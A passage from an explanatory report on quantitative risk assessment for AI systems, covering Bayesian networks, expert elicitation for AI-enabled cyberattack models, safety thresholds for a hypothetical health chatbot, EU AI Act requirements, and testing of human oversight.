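The proposal also has problems that better measurements would not solve. A single multiplier raises or lowers the risk of every scenario together, but a prominent list of danger signs might reduce missed emergencies while increasing unnecessary hospital visits. The upper limit of 2 seems too low, since even moderate dependence made the nurse's miss rate 15 times as high. Counting more trust as better alignment would be a mistake if the system is often wrong. Flehmig and colleagues discuss a formula from a 2024 textbook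 by Hendrycks that gives each hazard its own factors for exposure and vulnerability. This avoids the first problem, but the formula has no term for the organisation.

Flehmig and colleagues accept that a conventional risk formula can already include these influences through its probabilities, but worry that analysts will overlook them. For now, their three parts work better as a checklist. An assessor who finds that operators don't understand a monitor should lower the probability that they respond correctly. Multiplying the total risk as well would count the same problem twice.

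### Linking causes in a Bayesian network

The event tree used separate rates for users believing wrong advice and ignoring right advice, but both rates may depend on how much a user trusts the chatbot. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence in a diagram where each node is an event or quantity and each arrow means that one affects the probability of another. In this invented example, 40% of the chatbot's users trust it highly.

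| | High trust | Low trust | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Believe wrong advice | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Ignore right advice | 15% | 40% | 30% |

The averages match the event tree, so the network also gives 6,300 missed cases, but it can be used to predict how that number changes with trust. If a redesign raised the share of highly trusting users to 70%, 75% of users would believe wrong advice and 22.5% would ignore right advice. Missed cases would fall to 5,025, with 750 from believing wrong advice and 4,275 from ignoring right advice, although more people would be harmed by believing wrong advice. If the chatbot were wrong more than a third of the time, the same increase in trust would raise the number of missed cases.

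A network can also use evidence about an outcome to update the probability of a cause. If the health service learns that someone believed wrong advice, the probability that this person had high trust in the chatbot rises from 40% to 60%. The accuracy of this calculation depends on the accuracy of the diagram. If people stay at home because they can't get to a hospital, and the network has no node for that, the calculation may give too high a probability that they had low trust in the chatbot.

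In December 2025, researchers led by the organisation SaferAI applied these methods to criminals and governments that use AI for hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates

$$\text{annual damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

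The first two terms describe human behaviour. AI could increase the total harm from attacks by persuading more people to attempt them, even if it made none of those people more skilful.

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps. If an attacker has to complete every step, the network multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on success in the step before. If either of two independent methods would be enough, the chance of success is

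$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B)$$

The networks leave out some human responses. For example, more people might attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but the networks do not link those two factors. They also leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

No experiment can measure how many more criminals would attempt an attack if they had a better AI model, so Murray and colleagues relied on estimates from nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 they had approached. Each expert considered hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks. For each task, they estimated the value of a factor in the risk model if that were the hardest task an AI system could reliably complete.

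Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the procedure, which follows a standard protocol called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate):

1. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
2. The experts discuss their estimates and reasons, with experienced forecasters asking questions.
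3. Each expert privately revises their estimates.
4. The researchers combine the revised estimates.

To combine the experts' answers, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each one and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run drew every factor from the same expert, because an expert's answers may be related. For example, an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect more successful attacks. Mixing one expert's number of attackers with another's chance of success could produce a scenario that neither believes.

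The procedure was demanding. For example, the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies required up to 50 estimates from each expert in each round. Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate was three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, and another expert gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty. Experts whose estimates were far from the group average did not consistently report wider uncertainty.

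To cover all nine models, Murray and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They could compare these simulated experts with people only on the ransomware model. The two sets of probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average and by at most 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower.

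These differences multiply, so if one group's estimates for attackers, attempts and damage are each half the other's, its estimate of total damage will be one-eighth as large. In the ransomware model, the human experts' predicted increase in total risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the people did, but all five were the same model with different instructions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. They also sometimes predicted that an AI system able to complete harder tasks would add less risk, even though they were told it could also complete the easier ones.

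In two of the nine models, the simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI reduced the risk. Their reason was that AI tools might mislead or slow down attackers, but part of the reduction came from the shape of the uncertainty around their best guesses. Suppose an attack will most likely cause $1 million in damage but could cause $20 million. The average is then well above $1 million. An estimator who keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million lowers the average without giving any reason to expect less damage.

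For an ordinary product, an assessor can often measure behaviour instead of relying on opinion. The health service, for example, can measure how many users ignore the chatbot's advice. Expert estimates are more useful for steps that nobody can safely test, or for deciding which step to study first, which requires only a plausible range. Murray and colleagues also used their simulations to compare which factors were most worth studying, by calculating how much the distribution of total risk would change if each factor were known. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so no single study would resolve most of it, unlike in the chatbot example.

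### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

A figure such as "6,300 missed cases" looks like a measurement even when it comes from guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns of quantitative bias, the tendency to give numbers too much weight because they seem precise. Leveson and Thomas go further in the objection mentioned earlier, denying that the assumptions behind failure probabilities hold for software or people.

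Ranges capture only part of the uncertainty, because they assume the model has the right structure. The chatbot simulation gave 3,600 to 9,000 missed cases, but that range does not allow for an error rate that doubles after an update, or for a group of users nobody studied. The hacking models probably also understate rare disasters, since the experts estimated averages and their uncertainty about those averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

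They defend publishing the numbers because words can hide disagreement. When two experts say that AI will "significantly" increase attacks, one may mean by 20% and the other by a factor of ten. Numbers show this difference and where in the model it arises. Numbers also make a forecast easier to refute. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage doesn't change, something in the model is probably wrong.

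A reviewer can also check individual numbers. Murray and colleagues tested this by sending a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and spotting a false estimate is easier than producing an accurate one.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) suggests a compromise for risks with little or no history. Assessors trace how a system's capabilities could lead to harm, then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

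Bands suit a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody can defend the difference between a 2% and a 3% chance of it. They are too coarse for many product decisions. Halving how often users ignore the chatbot's advice would reduce missed cases from 6,300 to 3,450, but a band from 1,000 to 10,000 would include both numbers, so the most effective improvement would appear to make no difference.

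A model can also help an assessor compare improvements when it can't give a reliable total. Across both full ranges in the chatbot simulation, halving ignored advice prevents at least 1,425 missed cases, while halving the chatbot's errors prevents at most 325. The assessor can therefore choose between the two without knowing whether the true total is nearer to 3,600 or 9,000. The assessor would need to reconsider that choice if the chatbot's error rate turned out to be much higher than 5%, or if believing wrong advice led to far worse injuries than ignoring correct advice.

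## Using uncertain results in a safety decision

A risk model or a study with people usually produces a range of possible harm, but an assessor still has to recommend whether to release the system, restrict who can use it or for what, redesign it, or study it further. The assessor chooses by comparing the range with a threshold, which is the most harm that those responsible are willing to accept. Those responsible should set the threshold before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

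### Comparing a cautious bound with the threshold

Suppose the health service will accept that at most 5% of people with an urgent condition stay at home because the chatbot wrongly reassured them. It chose 5% because its phone line makes the same mistake about that often. It tests three chatbots, with these invented results:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at home after wrong advice | 30 of 1,000 | 3 of 100 | 30 of 1,000 |
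| Average | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Upper bound (95% confidence) | 4.0% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Who was affected | All groups about equally | Too few people to tell | 21 of the 100 people with limited English, 9 of the other 900 |
| Decision | Release | Study further | Restrict and redesign |

An assessor who looked only at the average would release all three chatbots. Chatbot A's upper bound, the highest rate reasonably compatible with its result, is below 5%, but chatbot B could easily be worse than the phone line. Chatbot C has the same bound as A, yet it endangers about a fifth of the people with limited English. The service could send them straight to an interpreter on the phone line while the developer rewrites the replies.

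This rule protects visitors from a bad chatbot, but with a small study it will also reject most good ones. In a study of 100 people, a chatbot passes only if no more than one of them stays at home after wrong advice. A chatbot with a true rate of 3% would pass about 19% of the time with 100 people and about 94% of the time with 1,000. A developer who wants a safe product approved therefore has a reason to pay for a larger study.

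The service also needs a threshold for people who ignore correct advice, because they made up most of the missed cases in the earlier risk model.

### Deciding whether to collect more data

More data is worth collecting only if it could change the decision. If chatbot B's developer tested 300 more people and found the same rate, the total would be 12 of 400 and the upper bound would be about 4.8%, which is below the 5% limit for release. The developer should choose the number of extra participants in advance. Checking the bound after every participant and stopping as soon as it fell below 5% would give a dangerous chatbot many chances to pass.

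If 12 of 100 people had stayed at home after wrong advice, the true rate would probably be at least 7%. A larger study would almost certainly confirm that the chatbot fails, so the money would be better spent on redesigning it.

If a chatbot is better than the phone line, waiting for data also delays its benefits. The service could release chatbot B with a nurse checking every reply that tells someone to stay at home. This would provide more evidence about the chatbot's errors, but little about how visitors respond to unchecked advice, because the nurse would correct many of the errors before visitors saw them.

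### Typical users now and skilled users later

To find out how typical users fare with a system today, researchers recruit ordinary users, give them no training and report how much their results vary. To find out how well the most skilled users could perform with it in future, they recruit capable people, train them, allow several attempts and focus mainly on the best results.

Misuse assessments need the second kind of study, because a few capable attackers can do most of the damage. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a weapon with a model's help, and 990 have no chance while the other ten each have a 50% chance. The average success rate is only 0.5%, but about five people would succeed. A random sample of 100 would miss all ten capable people about 35% of the time. Attackers can also practise and share methods. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees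 aimed at least partly to measure worst-case misuse.

Both questions matter for consumer safety. The number of people the health chatbot harms next month depends on how typical visitors use it. But one visitor may discover that claiming to have chest pain gets a faster appointment and post the tip online, where thousands of people could use it. Skilled users can also show how much harm a better design might prevent. If trained volunteers reach the right decision 90% of the time and ordinary visitors 60%, clearer questions and replies from the chatbot might close part of the gap.

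### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to assess the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, testing must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Developers will therefore have to set thresholds in advance, but Article 9 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or what level of confidence is required. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching the Act's requirements to how severe and uncertain each risk is.

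The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines foreseeable misuse as using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from predictable human behaviour. An example would be asking the health chatbot about someone who has collapsed instead of calling an ambulance. The developer also has to assess the risk that a visitor believes a wrong answer, because that visitor is using the chatbot as intended.

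Under *Article 14* of the Act, the design of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. For the chatbot, this would cover nurses who review its advice, but not its visitors.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to two dates:

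- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also relaxed companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and now requires them only to take measures to support that understanding.

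One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would give developers a recognised way to show compliance. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update. Developers therefore have little official guidance on how to test oversight or how many people to include in the tests.

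### Participant numbers for medical devices and cars

Two older industries do have expected numbers. In the United States, the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* advises manufacturers on testing whether people can use a device safely. A presentation from the National Academies recommends five to eight people per user group for early tests and 15 to 25 for the final one. It describes the FDA's minimum of 15 as a requirement, but the FDA's guidance is not legally binding.

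ISO 26262, a voluntary car industry standard on failures of electrical and electronic systems, classes each hazard partly by the share of drivers who could avoid harm. A hazard is "simply controllable" if at least 99% could, "normally controllable" if 90% to 99% could, and "difficult to control" if fewer than 90% could. The 2018 edition accepts a test with 20 drivers as evidence that a hazard is "normally controllable" if all 20 avoid harm. The table uses these numbers in the earlier formula for studies with no failures.

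| Test | People | Failure rates ruled out if nobody fails (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing a problem that affects one person in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early device test | 8 | Above 31% | 57% |
| Final device test | 15 | Above 18% | 79% |
| Driver test | 20 | Above 14% | 88% |
| Enough to show that 90% cope | 29 | Above 10% | 95% |
| Enough to show that 99% cope | 299 | Above 1% | Almost 100% |

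Twenty successful drivers therefore show that at least 86% of drivers would cope, slightly short of the 90% that the class requires. Fifteen device users provide even weaker evidence about how often people fail, but the device test is mainly meant to find design faults. Testers also ask participants about mistakes, close calls and difficulties, so one person's confusion can reveal a problem even if nobody else has it. An assessor could use this method to find confusing wording in the health chatbot, but should not cite 15 successful users as proof that harm is rare.

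ISO 26262 is also a poor fit for a chatbot that gives bad advice even though no part has failed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers from a system's limitations or foreseeable misuse. EUCAR (2022), a code of practice from the European carmakers' research association, covers driver monitoring and misplaced trust as well as controllability.

### Testing whether human oversight works

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws such as the AI Act require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. People pay less attention when they watch a system that is usually right, so they are less ready to act when it fails. If they miss the failure, they may take the blame for a bad design. After the Uber crash described earlier, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement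 with the victim's family.

The criticism is partly unfair to the AI Act. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 9 requires testing to ensure that they comply with the requirements in the same section of the Act, including those in Article 14. A regulator could interpret this as requiring evidence that oversight works. But Article 14 does not specify a test or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a developer might argue that training and a stop button are enough.

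*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the problem of testing human oversight. A checklist can confirm that nurses were warned about automation bias, but an experiment is needed to find out whether they catch an AI system's errors. For example, 30 nurses could each review a normal shift's worth of simulated cases with one wrong AI answer planted in them. If 18 nurses caught it, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%. A safety plan that relied on nurses catching 80% of errors would need changing. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because nurses who keep finding errors will stay more alert than they would at work.

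Htin's own remedy has a similar weakness. He proposes that courts presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless the developer shows that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. That is easier to prove than what share of errors people catch, but it would not show that anyone could catch them. His proposals to train people on failures and require them to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's are more promising, and an experiment like the one with the nurses could test both.

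### Reporting the evidence

Regulators and outside experts can check a developer's decision only if it publishes enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard asks for details in six areas:

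1. The threat that the test is relevant to, and what results would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability.
2. The number and type of questions, and how the developer scored the answers.
3. The exact model version, the safeguards in place and the methods used to get the model's best performance.
4. The results, with their uncertainty and the number of runs.
5. How people performed on the same test, or why there is no such comparison.
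6. What the developer concluded, what evidence would prove it wrong, how long it had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone disagreed.

Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

STREAM is designed for model-only tests, with preliminary guidance on human uplift studies in an appendix. It also measures how fully a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a weak test could get full marks. The same goes for studies with people, where a reader should look for both full details and signs of trouble:

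| What to ask of a published human study | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Who took part? | The report calls them "novices" without describing their skills |
| What could the comparison group use? | The report does not mention AI summaries in search results |
| Which model did people use? | It names the product but not the version or its safeguards |
| When did the researchers choose the main outcome? | The outcome differs from the one in the registered plan |
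| How large could the effect be? | It reports "no significant difference" without a range |
| What happened to people who dropped out? | It gives results only for those who finished |
| What result would have changed the decision? | The threshold appears only after the results |

Many studies would be hard to check in this way. Three of the 16 studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. McCaslin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes a controlled trial of AI help with planning bioweapons. They add that such a trial is less useful if outsiders can't examine its methods.

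### The objection that human studies are too slow and costly

Developers replace models every few months, while a study with people can take longer than that to plan, run and analyse. Newer models were already available when the results of the Active Site trial came out in 2026. Nobody could repeat a trial of that size for every release. The practitioners' proposals would reduce the problem in different ways.

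Designing realistic tasks takes time, so a shared library of tasks would make each new study faster and let researchers compare models. However, participants may find published tasks online, as some did in the biology study described earlier, and developers may train models on them, so the library would need to keep some tasks secret.

A developer can keep the tested version of a model available after replacing it. Researchers can then compare the old and new versions directly in a smaller study, although the old result is still out of date.

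A staged release gives a product to some users first, which produces evidence without holding back the whole launch. It is suitable when the developer can notice and stop harms early, but not when the model could help someone cause a catastrophe or its weights are public.

**Studies of the interface.** A list of danger signs may help visitors to the health chatbot whichever model writes the replies. If a large trial showed that the list made people less likely to ignore correct advice, the service could check that the list still worked after an update by testing it with only a few hundred visitors. The service should still do this check, because people may stop reading the list as the chatbot becomes more reliable.

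An assessor can also reuse measurements of human behaviour. Suppose a new version of the chatbot in the earlier risk model gave wrong advice 3% of the time instead of 5%, while 60% of people still believed wrong advice and 30% still ignored correct advice. Missed cases would fall from 6,300 to

$$20{,}000 \times (0.03 \times 0.60 + 0.97 \times 0.30) = 6{,}180$$

The assessor could estimate the new error rate by having a small group of people consult the updated chatbot, then check whether their reactions had changed.

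Some decisions don't require a new study of reliance. Suppose conversations with users show, with 95% confidence, that the new version gives wrong advice to at most 4% of people with urgent conditions. Even if they all believed it and stayed at home, the rate would be below the service's 5% threshold for wrong reassurance. The service could then spend its research budget on finding out why people ignore correct advice.
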